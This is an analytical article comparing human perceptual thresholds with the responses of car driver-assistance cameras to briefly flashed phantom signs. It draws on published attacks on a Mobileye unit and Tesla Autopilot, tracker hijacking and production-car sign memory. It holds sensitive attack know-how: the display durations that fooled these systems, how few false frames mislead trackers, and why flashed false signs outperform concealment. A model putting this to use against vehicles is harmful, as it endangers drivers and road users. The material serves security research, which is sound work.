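# Perceptual thresholds of humans and machines for brief adversarial visual stimuli

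## What counts as seeing a flash and what counts as being fooled by it

A brief adversarial stimulus is an image or light shown for a fraction of a second to make a machine vision system err. Much of the research on such stimuli concerns cars, because many now have a forward-facing camera and software that recognizes road signs and detects pedestrians. A false stop sign flashed on a roadside screen can make such a car warn its driver, brake or stop. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus, addresses whether the driver would see the sign too. Judging the danger requires knowing the shortest display time at which the car responds to an image and the shortest at which a person sees it.

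The best-known experiments come from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) introduced split-second phantom attacks, in which two commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS) treated a flat picture as a real object although it appeared for only "a few milliseconds". The picture is shown so briefly to hide it from the driver. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues proposed future work to test whether a sign flashed inside an advertisement could fool a car "in an invisible manner". Yisroel Mirsky was less cautious, saying the driver "won't even notice at all" in Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a Wired report.

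The durations that worked are much longer than a few milliseconds. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) needed 100 ms to fool the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that owners fit to the windscreen, and nothing shorter worked. The Wired report gives an eighth of a second (125 ms) for the same device and 0.42 seconds to trick a Tesla reliably. Sources conflict on the best-known demonstration, in which a Tesla stopped for a sign in a billboard advertisement. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, the web page that accompanies the paper, say the Tesla stopped for a sign shown for 125 ms, while the Wired report links that duration to the Mobileye and says the sign in the billboard video lasted half a second. Half a second is the safer figure, since it is consistent with the 0.42 seconds.

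If "a few milliseconds" means up to five, the working durations are 20 to 100 times as long as the definition. A car's indicator lamp, flashing ninety times a minute with equal light and dark, stays on for a third of a second at a time and is easy to see. People may still notice an image shown for only a few milliseconds. A photographer's flash lasts about a millisecond, and everyone in the room sees it. Duration alone therefore does not determine whether a stimulus is hidden, and "hidden" can mean several things.

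### Driver-assistance systems, levels and phantoms

A car's driver-assistance system uses sensor data to warn the driver, or to brake and steer. To interpret camera images, it uses an object detector, a model that finds and labels objects in a single frame and gives each a confidence score. Other software uses this output to determine whether to light a dashboard symbol, sound an alarm or apply the brakes.

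Engineers classify these systems with the scale in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car. A one-page chart from PAVE (2026), a coalition that explains automated vehicles to the public, shows who is driving at each level. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, a Level 2 feature does both, and the driver must constantly supervise either one. From Level 3 up, the person behind the wheel is not driving while the feature is on, but at Level 3 they must take over when the feature requests it.

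Warnings and automatic emergency braking do not fit well into the SAE scale of driving automation. The SAE chart lists them under Level 0, as momentary assistance, but the text of the standard leaves them out of its taxonomy because they do not perform any part of the driving task on a sustained basis. They matter here as much as higher-level systems, because a brief false image of a pedestrian can trigger emergency braking and cause a collision even in a car with no driving automation.

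The automation level affects which facts about the human matter. Up to Level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road, and Tesla relied on this when it wrote to the Ben-Gurion team that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over. Mirsky replied that people do not use it that way. Both can be right, because SAE International defines a driver's role by the system's design, not by the driver's conduct. A driver who neglects the road during adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. At Level 3, the person is allowed to look elsewhere, so the claim that "the driver would have noticed" is much weaker.

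A phantom is a projected or displayed picture of an object, without depth, that a driving system treats as the real object. Phantoms need not be brief. *bAdvertisement* (2022) put them in printed advertisements, which last as long as the poster does, and also describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, with no attacker involved. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector displayed false lane lines on a test track for seconds, where both the camera and bystanders could see them. Evidence that phantoms fool cars therefore doesn't show that brief phantoms do, much less that drivers miss them. Some brief adversarial stimuli are also not phantoms, because a short pulse of light can disturb a camera without depicting anything.

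### Two ladders

A driver or a car goes through several steps before responding to a flash of light, and a stimulus can get past one step but fail at the next. The table lists the steps for each.

| Observer | Step | What counts as a response |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Detection | The viewer can tell that something appeared |
| Person | Recognition | The viewer can tell what appeared, for instance a stop sign |
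| Person | Noticing | A viewer who is busy with another task and expects nothing reports the stimulus |
| Driving system | Recording | Light from the stimulus changes the camera's image |
| Driving system | Labelling | The object detector finds an object and gives it a label |
| Driving system | Confirmation | The software accepts the object, often after detections in several frames |
| Driving system | Action | The car displays a symbol, warns, brakes or steers |

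Each human step has its own threshold. The detection threshold is the duration at which a person can tell, at a stated success rate, that something appeared, and the recognition threshold is the duration at which the same person can tell what it was. The noticing threshold is the duration at which a stated share of busy, unsuspecting people report the stimulus. It is measured across people rather than trials because an experimenter can surprise a person only about once. After that, the person is on the lookout, and the test measures detection instead.

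The threshold for noticing is also not always higher than the threshold for recognition. A driver in traffic may notice a flicker at the roadside without knowing what it was, while a rested viewer in a dark room recognises a sign that no driver would report. Recognition and noticing differ mainly in the state of the viewer, so a result for one cannot be used as a result for the other.

Whether a machine records a flash depends on its camera's timing. The frame period is the interval between successive frames, and the exposure time is the part of that interval during which the sensor collects light. A short enough flash can fall between two exposures and go unrecorded. Many systems also apply a confirmation rule, which requires an object to appear in several frames before the system acts on it, so they don't act on a single-frame detection. The machine response threshold is the flash duration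 at which a driving system gives a stated response in a stated share of trials. The response must be stated because the same car can have one threshold for showing a symbol and a longer one for braking.

A viewer who sees a flicker in the corner of an advertisement but cannot name it has detected the flash without recognizing it. Mirsky's claim in the Wired report conflates detection with recognition. He says that the driver will not notice, then adds that the car will simply react and its occupants "won't understand why". A driver who saw the flicker but could not identify the sign would refute the first statement and support the second. Recognition may matter more to an accident investigator, because a witness who remembers only "something flashing" has little to report. Even a flicker might be a useful hint to a driver who must decide at once whether to override the brakes, though this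 is a guess and would need its own experiment. An experimenter who has not chosen between detection and recognition beforehand can report either result as the finding.

Whether a flash fools a driver-assistance device also depends on which response is counted. The Mobileye unit has a camera, a small display and an audible alert, but it cannot brake. In their drone demonstration, Nassi and colleagues got it to show a 90 km/h limit on a city road where the limit was 30, and the car did nothing. A 100 ms flash is enough to fool the device if "fooled" means that a false symbol appears, but no flash of any length can fool it if the word means that the car brakes. The 100 ms figure is therefore a threshold for display, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a Tesla's braking as though both measured how easily a car is fooled.

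Even a displayed symbol can be hard to score. The same team projected speed-limit signs with 21 different numbers, nearly all of which appear on no real sign. Six produced something on the display, but five of them appeared as a different value. For example, 69 appeared as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. A projected 69 displayed as 60 would count as a success in a test concerned with false speed limits, but might not in one concerned with an attacker's control over the car.

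Some systems also store a detected sign until the car has passed its position, which the literature calls spatial memorization, or more plainly, sign memory. The symbol can then stay on the dashboard long after the flash ends, so the time it stays lit does not show how long the flash lasted.

The ladders also differ in what counts as failure, since people fail by missing the flash and the car fails by responding to it. A person who recognises a projected stop sign has not been fooled, because the person can also see that it is a projection. Visitors to the project page are asked whether they would consider the projected person and road sign real, a question that relies on this distinction. A long human threshold and a short machine threshold are therefore both undesirable, and any dangerous durations lie above the machine's threshold and below the human's.

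### The psychometric function

No duration separates images that a person always sees from images that the same person never sees. At intermediate durations the viewer succeeds on some trials and fails on others, and the same is true of a camera system, since the flash falls at a different point in the frame cycle each time. Researchers describe this gradual change with a psychometric function, a curve that gives the probability of a response for each strength or duration of a stimulus. With duration as the variable, the usual form is

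ψ(d) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(d; α, β)

- d is the duration of the stimulus, and ψ(d) is the probability of the response under study, for instance a "yes" or a correct answer.
- F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It stands for the perceptual process itself, without guesses or slips.
- α sets the location of F along the duration axis, so that a larger α means that the observer needs a longer image.
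- β sets how steeply F rises.
- γ is the lower limit of the curve, the rate of positive or correct responses with no visible stimulus.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of failures that have nothing to do with the stimulus. The curve levels off at 1 − λ.

The meaning of γ changes with the task. Prins and Kingdom (2018) explain in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* that γ is the false-alarm rate when the viewer answers yes or no to single presentations. In a forced-choice task, the viewer must pick which of m presentations held the target, and γ is 1/m, the rate of success by guessing. The formula also applies to a car, where γ is how often the system reports a sign when the screen shows none, and λ is how often it misses even a long presentation, perhaps because of glare on the lens.

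In an invented example, a viewer gives yes-or-no answers with γ = 0.05 and λ = 0.02. F is the Weibull function, a common choice, F = 1 − exp(−(d/α)^β), with α = 100 ms and β = 3. At 50 ms, F is 0.12 and the viewer says yes on about 16% of trials. At 100 ms, F is 0.63 and the viewer says yes on about 64%. At 200 ms, F is practically 1 and the viewer says yes on 98%, the highest rate possible given the lapses.

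A threshold is one point on this curve. In the example, F reaches 0.01 at 22 ms, 0.5 at 88 ms and 0.99 at 166 ms, and a writer who doesn't specify the level of F could mean any of these by "the threshold". Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, use the halfway point of F unless they state otherwise. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* sets the threshold at 75% correct in a two-choice task, with a guess rate of 50% and a lapse rate of 1.75%, which puts F at about 0.52, close to the halfway point.

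The published figures for cars are less well defined. For the Mobileye, Nassi and colleagues mention "a few experiments" and a duration that sufficed, but no success rate, so it is hard to say where on the curve their 100 ms lies. The Tesla's 0.42 seconds is the duration for reliable success, which belongs near the top of the curve. Comparing it with a human threshold at 75% correct makes the car look slower than it is, because that threshold lies near the middle of the human curve. In the invented example, this mistake alone would nearly double the number.

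Lapses can distort a result badly. Wichmann and Hill describe a viewer who completes six 50-trial blocks of a two-choice detection task but blinks on the last trial, at the strongest stimulus, and guesses wrong. If the analyst assumes that viewers never lapse (λ = 0), that one blink cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the analyst lets λ vary within a narrow range, the slope is 1.062. Wichmann and Hill cap λ at 0.06, on the view that a trained observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. A study of drivers can't use that cap, because drivers also look at mirrors, the road ahead and their passengers, and so will miss some long and obvious images. Those misses, which would be noise in the laboratory, are part of what the study is trying to measure.

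Every threshold also holds only for a stated contrast, size, position and background. In eye testing, *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* fits a separate curve for each size of its small test lights. The Mobileye device never detected a projected sign less than 16 cm across, and projected signs worked better in the evening and at night than by day. Those tests also used a white screen and a car moving at about 25 km/h, so the 100 ms figure applies to a large enough, bright enough sign on a plain background at low speed.

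Position matters for people too, and the Ben-Gurion team evidently thought so. According to the Wired report, they developed an algorithm to find the parts of a video frame that would attract the least notice, and placed the half-second sign there. They would have had little reason to do this if half a second were already too short to see. They were probably relying on the viewer's attention being elsewhere. If so, the claim that drivers miss the sign is about noticing, and measuring the shortest visible flash would neither support nor refute it.

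### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A yes-or-no answer depends on both how well the observer can tell a flash from no flash and how ready the observer is to say yes. If two observers have the same eyesight, but one reports every glimmer and the other says yes only when certain, simply counting "yes" answers will give the first a shorter threshold.

Psychologists separate the two with blank trials, in which no flash appears. A "yes" to a flash is a hit and a "yes" to a blank is a false alarm. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

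d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 50% gives z = 0, 60% gives 0.25 and 10% gives −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell flashes from blanks at all. Statistical software offers the calculation ready-made, for example in the functions that Knoblauch, in *Package 'psyphy'*, provides for several kinds of task.

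Suppose Anna says yes to 60% of flashes and 10% of blanks. Her d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. Ben says yes to 40% of flashes and 2% of blanks, so his d′ is −0.25 + 2.05, or about 1.8. Ben sees flashes better than Anna but reports fewer of them because his criterion, the amount of evidence he requires before he says yes, is stricter.

Plain accuracy would have ranked Anna above Ben, even though Ben is more sensitive. With equal numbers of flashes and blanks, Anna answers 75% of trials correctly and Ben 69%, because his caution makes him miss many flashes. If both adopted a neutral criterion, they would reach about 78% and 82%. (These figures, like d′ in its simple form, assume that the evidence on flash and blank trials follows normal curves of equal width.) A forced-choice task avoids most of this problem, since the viewer has to name the interval that held the flash and cannot decline.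 People who insist that they saw nothing sometimes choose correctly well above chance, and whether such a flash counts as "seen" again depends on what the experimenter decided to measure.

The criterion matters for drivers because one who reports nothing unusual on the billboard after a test drive may have missed the sign, or may have seen a flicker and thought it not worth mentioning. Instructions, embarrassment and the wording of the question all shift the answer, even though the driver's eyesight stays the same.

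Machines also have a criterion, which is the cut-off a system applies to the object detector's confidence score. A stricter cut-off makes the system respond less often both to flashed phantoms and to real signs that are distant or half hidden. A manufacturer could therefore lengthen the machine response threshold without improving the system's ability to tell a phantom from a sign. To measure that ability, a tester has to present real signs too, count responses to them as hits and responses to phantoms as false alarms, and compute d′ from the two rates.

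## How a camera and its software turn a flash into a detection

A camera captures a false stop sign flashed on a roadside screen in one or more frames, and the object detector scores each frame separately. Tracking software then compares the detections across frames. Planning software acts only on detections that the tracker has accepted or signs stored in sign memory.

A processing stage can set the machine response threshold only if it needs the image to stay visible. Computing time delays the response but does not lengthen the flash that the system requires. Because a car could start to brake well after the screen has gone dark, timing its reaction does not measure its threshold.

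### Exposure and frames

Suppose that a camera starts an exposure of length e once every frame period T, and that a flash of duration d arrives at a random point in this cycle. Let one exposure run from time 0 to time e, and let the flash start at time s. The two overlap if the flash starts before the exposure ends (s < e) and ends after the exposure begins (s + d > 0). The start time must then lie between −d and e, a window of length d + e. The cycle repeats every T and all start times are equally likely, so

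P(some light recorded) = min(1, (d + e)/T)

To light an exposure from beginning to end, the flash must start by time 0 and last at least until time e. That leaves start times between e − d and 0, a window of length d − e. For a flash at least as long as the exposure,

P(one exposure fully covered) = min(1, (d − e)/T)

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 frames a second for the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, which makes the frame interval T 27.8 ms. If the exposure time e is 10 ms (an assumption), a 15 ms flash leaves some light in a frame with probability 0.90 but covers a full exposure with probability only 0.18, so the recorded image is usually fainter than that of a steady sign. A 5 ms flash, at the upper end of "a few milliseconds", leaves some light in a frame with probability 0.54 and adds at most half the light of a steady sign.

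Any flash longer than T + e, here 37.8 ms, fully covers at least one exposure. For longer flashes, the number of covered exposures is (d − e)/T rounded either up or down. The table applies the formulas to the four frame rates that Feldman and colleagues list for seven driver-assistance cameras, again with e at 10 ms.

| Frames per second | Frame period | 15 ms flash: some light | 15 ms flash: full exposure | Flash certain to cover an exposure | Exposures covered in 100 ms | Exposures covered in 416 ms |
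|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 41.7 ms | 0.60 | 0.12 | 51.7 ms | 2 or 3 | 9 or 10 |
| 30 | 33.3 ms | 0.75 | 0.15 | 43.3 ms | 2 or 3 | 12 or 13 |
| 36 | 27.8 ms | 0.90 | 0.18 | 37.8 ms | 3 or 4 | 14 or 15 |
| 60 | 16.7 ms | 1.00 | 0.30 | 26.7 ms | 5 or 6 | 24 or 25 |

Exposure time also matters, and cameras generally shorten it in bright light. With a 1 ms exposure at 36 frames a second, the 15 ms flash appears in a frame only 58% of the time, but it fully covers an exposure 50% of the time. In daylight, then, the camera misses more flashes but records most of those it catches at full strength. The formulas also assume that the whole frame is exposed at once and only once, which is not true of rolling shutters or multi-exposure cameras.

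Sampling cannot explain a threshold of hundreds of milliseconds. If it accounted for the 416 ms that reliably fooled a Tesla, the camera would have to run at about 2.5 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h would travel more than five metres between frames. The figure of 36 frames a second does not come from the Model X that Nassi and colleagues tested, and it describes recorded video, which may differ from what the driving software processes. Neither problem is nearly enough to explain the difference between 36 and 2.5 frames a second, so the explanation must lie in the later stages.

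### Scores and confirmation rules

A detector's score can change greatly from one frame to the next even if the object stays still. Feldman and colleagues used the Tesla's front camera to film a parked car for 30 seconds and switched on its emergency lights halfway through. They ran open-source detectors on the video because they had no access to Tesla's own detector. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores from three detectors fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. A flash that covers 14 exposures may therefore produce fewer than 14 detections.

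*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual confirmation rule, under which a tracker creates a new object only after H frames of steady detection and deletes an object only after R frames without a detection. The paper cites a recommended H of 0.2 times the frame rate and R of twice the frame rate, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. It reports that real deployments usually use smaller values, and it also tests H = 2 with R = 5.

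To cover H consecutive exposures, a flash must last at least (H − 1)T + e if it arrives at the best moment, and at least HT + e to work whenever it arrives, where T is the time between frames and e is the exposure time. At 30 frames a second with a 10 ms exposure, the minimum is 177 to 210 ms for a six-frame rule and 43 to 77 ms for a two-frame rule, depending on when the flash arrives. The Mobileye's 100 ms would fit a two- or three-frame rule at that frame rate, but so would other combinations of frame rate and rule.

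The Tesla's 416 ms is about twice as long as the recommended rule requires, but missed frames could explain the difference. At 36 frames a second, 0.2 seconds is about seven frames. If the detector finds the phantom in each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the average wait for H detections in a row is (1 − p^H)/((1 − p)p^H) frames. Seven in a row takes an average of 11 frames (about 300 ms) at p = 0.9 and 19 frames (about 520 ms) at p = 0.8. A stricter rule with a perfect detector could produce the same threshold, and a tester who sees only the car's response cannot tell which explanation is correct.

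The recommended settings make it much easier to add an object than to remove one. A 210 ms flash can get a phantom confirmed, and the tracker then keeps it for another two seconds with nothing on the screen. To erase a real object by suppressing its detections, an attacker has to succeed in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues calculate that this requires a success rate of over 98% per frame and say that no attack they knew of came close. The confirmation rule also applies to real pedestrians, so it delays the response to them.

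### How few false frames can mislead a tracker

Most trackers in driving systems use a design called tracking-by-detection. Each tracked object has a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position from its last position and velocity, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. The software matches detections to objects by comparing the detected boxes with the predicted ones, usually by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover.

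Jia and colleagues exploited the correction step in an attack they call tracker hijacking. If the detector briefly places a tracked car a little to one side of its true position, the filter calculates a false sideways velocity and the track drifts away. When the detections return to normal, the real car no longer overlaps the predicted box, so the tracker has to confirm it again. At the recommended settings, the false track lasts two seconds, while the real car is missing from the list for 0.2 seconds. So a parked car can seem to pull out, or a car in front can seem to leave the lane.

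On 20 recorded driving clips, the attack needed two or three false frames on average. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections. Nearly all attempts with three false frames succeeded. By contrast, attacks that only erased the detection succeeded at most 25% of the time unless they lasted for all R frames.

Later work supports the small number of frames but not the near-perfect success of the original method. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their own version on every pairing of four detectors and four trackers. It succeeded 98.1% of the time, and successful attempts took 2.8 frames on average. The most resistant tracker, from Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo, took 3.2. The method of Jia and colleagues succeeded only about a quarter as often on the same material. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025),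 in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, point out that the 2019 demonstration was purely digital, with a single tracked object. Ma and colleagues also tested a printed patch on the back of a real car, where 77.5% of attempts succeeded.

A tracker can fail without any false frames. Wang, Man and colleagues did not alter the camera image. They had one person or vehicle move near another in a way that the tracker's motion prediction handled badly, so the tracker assigned the identity of one to the other. In simulation, the attack always worked against SORT, a simple tracker, and worked up to 93% of the time against five others. In real-world attempts, simple manoeuvres that a person can perform worked up to 45% of the time.

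Newer trackers replace the separate filter with a learned memory that passes from frame to frame. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that this memory smooths out errors confined to one frame, but that an error that enters the memory can persist and spoil later matches. They argue that tracking-by-detection contains errors better because it matches each frame afresh. The matching does start afresh, but a hijacked track still keeps its false velocity for two seconds. In their tests, attacks on five learned-memory trackers raised identity errors more than tenfold. These attacks were either digital or simulations of physical interference with the camera sensor, so the results do not give a threshold for a flash.

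At 36 frames a second, a flash of 93 ms would always cover three exposures. Hijacking also requires an object that the system already tracks and a false detection in the right place beside it, so the hijacking results do not show that 100 ms is enough to defeat every tracker. A phantom on a billboard or an empty stretch of road has no track to take over, so it has to pass the full confirmation rule.

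### Component-level and system-level success

Component-level success is the share of frames in which the detector makes the intended error. System-level success is the share of runs in which the car does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stop line. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both for printed patches that hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed the signs from 45 m down to 4 m, recorded how often each detector found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner, and speed and steering control.

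The patches achieved component-level success of up to 71.2%, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph because the attacks failed near the distance at which it had to start braking. In one case, the car needed about 15 m to brake from 30 mph, and the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had confirmed the sign before the car had to brake. Redesigning the patches to account for braking distance and the tracker raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points.

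The 71.2% is misleading even as a component-level figure. It equals 100% minus the average detection rate over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 m that detector found no sign even without a patch. The same calculation for an untouched stop sign gives a "success" rate of 66%, so the patch added only about five percentage points.

A detector's frame-by-frame score can overstate or understate a flash's effect on the car. If a phantom lasts for three frames and the detector labels it in all three, component-level success is 100%, but a car that requires detections in six frames does not react. The score can also be too low, because a few detections may be enough to put a false sign into the car's memory.

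### Sign memory in production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial patches could hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from production cars instead of simulated ones. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Because they could not inspect the cars' software, they designed the patches using two publicly available detectors and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars.

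The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with the cars driven at 5 mph and each test repeated three times. Three published attack methods, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. All four cars recognised the ordinary signs every time.

| Car | Signs it recognises | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign | Sign memory |
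|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | Not found |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 12 | 2 (stop sign only) | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The patch never hid the sign in 28 combinations and hid it on all three runs in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Three runs per combination is a small number, since a patch that worked on 63% of runs would still fail three times in a row about one time in twenty. The team explain that each car already took over two hours to test and that the light would have changed during a longer session. They also say that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That claim is too strong, because the figure includes all sales of five brands, and they tested only one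 model from each of four.

While investigating the failures, they discovered sign memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. On every run, C2, C3 and C4 responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the patches failed, because a car needs only a single moment of correct detection to store the real sign. Their results show that memory cannot be the only reason, since all six attacks failed on C1, which showed no sign memory, and the only two successes were on C2, which has it. The patches may not have fooled most of the cars' detectors in the first place.

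### What memory does to the odds

To estimate system-level success without a fleet of cars, the team devised two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which make the system detect a false sign. Let D be the distance over which the detector can read the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest detection time that puts a sign into memory. On its approach, the car then has m = D/(vt) opportunities to store a sign. The tester divides the distance into n equal segments and measures the share of frames in each segment i in which the attack works, hᵢ for hiding and aᵢ for a false sign. Each segment contains m/n opportunities, so

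SysHA = ∏ hᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(m/n)

where ∏ means the product over all n segments. Hiding has to work at every opportunity, so its rates multiply. A false sign has to work only once, so SysAA is one minus the probability that it fails every time.

If an attack has a 0.3 probability of success at each of ten independent opportunities, a false sign is detected at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, while a real sign stays hidden through all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. When both attacks have the same success rate per opportunity, showing a false sign is at least as likely to succeed as hiding a real one. The largest possible gap between the two probabilities is 50 percentage points with two opportunities and 93.8 with five.

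Three earlier hiding attacks worked in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames when their designers had full access to the detector, but their SysHA scores were 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. The paper that proposed the second of these also proposed an appearing attack. The appearing attack worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack, but its SysAA was 87.6%, compared with the hiding attack's SysHA of 45.1%.

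These scores assume that the opportunities are independent, which may not be true. If glare or a poor viewing angle affects the whole approach, the opportunities are not independent, and in the extreme case both probabilities in the example return to 0.3. The metrics also use the share of successful frames as the probability of success at an opportunity, although a system may need several detections in a row to store a sign. If a false sign appears at random in 30% of frames and the system needs six detections in a row, the chance of storing the sign within 20 frames is below 1%.

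The value of t, the machine response threshold for storing a sign, is also uncertain. The three cars with memory always stored signs shown for one second, but the team tested no shorter times, so t could be anywhere below a second for these cars. The team therefore averaged their scores over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. For a sign readable from 30 m at 30 mph, that range gives from about 45 opportunities down to two.

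A single flash may get only one of the ten chances in the example, because it ends before most of them occur. Its probability of success is then 0.3, but if it succeeds, the false sign stays in memory until the car has passed. Concealing a real sign for the same fraction of a second has almost no effect, since the car can detect the sign before or after. Sign memory therefore makes a brief false sign more effective than brief concealment, even when each attack has only one chance. If an advertisement repeated the flash ten times during the approach, the probability of at least one success would return to 0.97, assuming the attempts are independent.

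This is an inference from the design of the memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested printed patches rather than flashes, and they tried to make the production cars miss real signs, not detect false ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested false speed-limit and children-crossing signs on production cars. Researchers drove past the signs ten times per scenario, and the cars displayed them on 97% of runs. The signs stayed in place throughout each approach, so the result doesn't show how briefly a false sign could appear and still be displayed.

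The same researchers moved the car away after each run and made sure its memory was clear, because a sign stored in one trial can produce the response in the next. The three cars in the NDSS study that recognise speed limits display a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign, so a tester who flashes a speed-limit sign at one of them while it is parked would see no response at any duration, even if the car had already stored the sign.

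## Measuring the shortest image a driving system responds to

All the display times quoted so far for brief phantoms come from the Ben-Gurion team's tests of two products, the Mobileye 630 PRO and the Tesla Model X. The experiments differ in ways that affect the threshold, including whether the car moved, what displayed the sign, how often the team showed it and what they counted as a response.

### A projected speed sign and the Mobileye

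For the 2019 test, Nassi and colleagues projected a sign onto a white screen from about 2.5 m away and drove a Renault Captur fitted with the Mobileye in a straight line at about 25 km/h. To test the effect of daylight, they made 20 drives for every hour of the day. They also projected a speed sign in seven wrong shapes, including a star and an arrow, and the device recognised none of them. It did recognise speed signs in the wrong colours, including one in black and white.

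Nassi and colleagues mention only "a few experiments" on duration. They do not list which durations below 100 ms failed or how many times they tried each. They published the test and its result again at a 2021 workshop without adding these details.

They suggest that the camera's frame rate probably explains the failures. Suppose that the device needs only one good frame and that each exposure lasts 10 ms. For 100 ms to be the shortest display that always works, the camera would have to take about 11 frames a second. A sign shown for 50 ms would then still cover a full exposure 44% of the time, so it would sometimes work. A rule that the device must detect the sign in two or three frames before responding fits the result better, because no flash shorter than the minimum set by the rule can work. But a few experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations, since a sign that works 44% of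 the time will fail three times in a row about one time in six.

Distance could also explain some of the failures. The device recognised signs from roughly 5 to 16 m away, depending on their size. At 25 km/h, the car covers the last 16 m in 2.3 seconds and the last 5 m in 0.7 seconds. A flash that appeared before the car was in range would fail whatever its duration. Nassi and colleagues do not say where the car was when the sign appeared.

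### Twenty-four videos for a Tesla

The team tested the Tesla more systematically. They set up a white screen 2 m in front of a Model X and used a projector running at 24 frames a second to play 24 videos of a stop sign. In the first video, the sign appeared for one frame (about 42 ms) in each of 24 seconds, in the first frame of the first second, the second frame of the next, and so on. In the second video, it lasted two frames, which left 23 possible starting positions. The last video showed it once, for a full second. A sign lasting k frames appeared 25 − k times, for a total of 300 showings across the videos.

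For each duration, the team divided the number of detections by the number of showings. They report that the car detected every sign lasting longer than 416 ms. Ten frames last 416.7 ms, so the shortest duration at which the car detected every sign could be ten frames or eleven (458 ms).

The Tesla must have been standing still, because a car cannot drive towards a screen 2 m away for 24 seconds. Its response therefore could not have been braking, and was presumably a symbol on the dashboard. That makes the 416 ms a threshold for displaying a symbol, like the Mobileye's 100 ms. We cannot infer from it how long a sign must last to make a moving Tesla brake.

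The team varied when the sign appeared within each second because a phantom in real use could appear in any frame. However, this covers few points in the camera's own frame cycle. Each showing starts 25 projector frames, or 1,041.7 ms, after the previous one. A camera running at 36 frames a second takes 37.5 frames in that time, so the signs start at two points in its cycle. At 30 frames a second they start at four points, and at 24 they always start at the same one. Small errors in the two clocks would spread these points a little. The starting point changes the threshold by at most about one camera frame, which matters little at 416 ms but could determine the result for a sign that lasts only one or two projector frames.

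### The billboard and the pedestrian

*Demo*, a 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes the test in which a Tesla stopped for an advertisement. The team put a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road to stand in for a billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, edited to show a stop sign in the upper left corner for 500 ms. The team engaged Autopilot at the beginning of the road, and the car stopped as it approached the screen. The car had HW3, the newer of the two Autopilot hardware versions in the team's experiments.

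This is the team's best evidence that a brief sign can make a car brake, but they do not say how many attempts they made or mention any run with the unaltered advertisement. A car might slow down for the television itself, which stood in the road. The team reports that Autopilot identified the stop sign, which supports their explanation, but a few runs without the sign would have been stronger evidence.

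The duration is also uncertain. Nassi and colleagues say that the sign occupied "nine consecutive frames (500 ms)", which implies 18 frames a second, an unusual rate for video. Nine frames last 375 ms at 24 frames a second and 300 ms at 30. At either rate, the car would have stopped for a sign shown for less than 416 ms, the duration at which detection was complete in the other test. The paper gives no frame rate that would resolve this.

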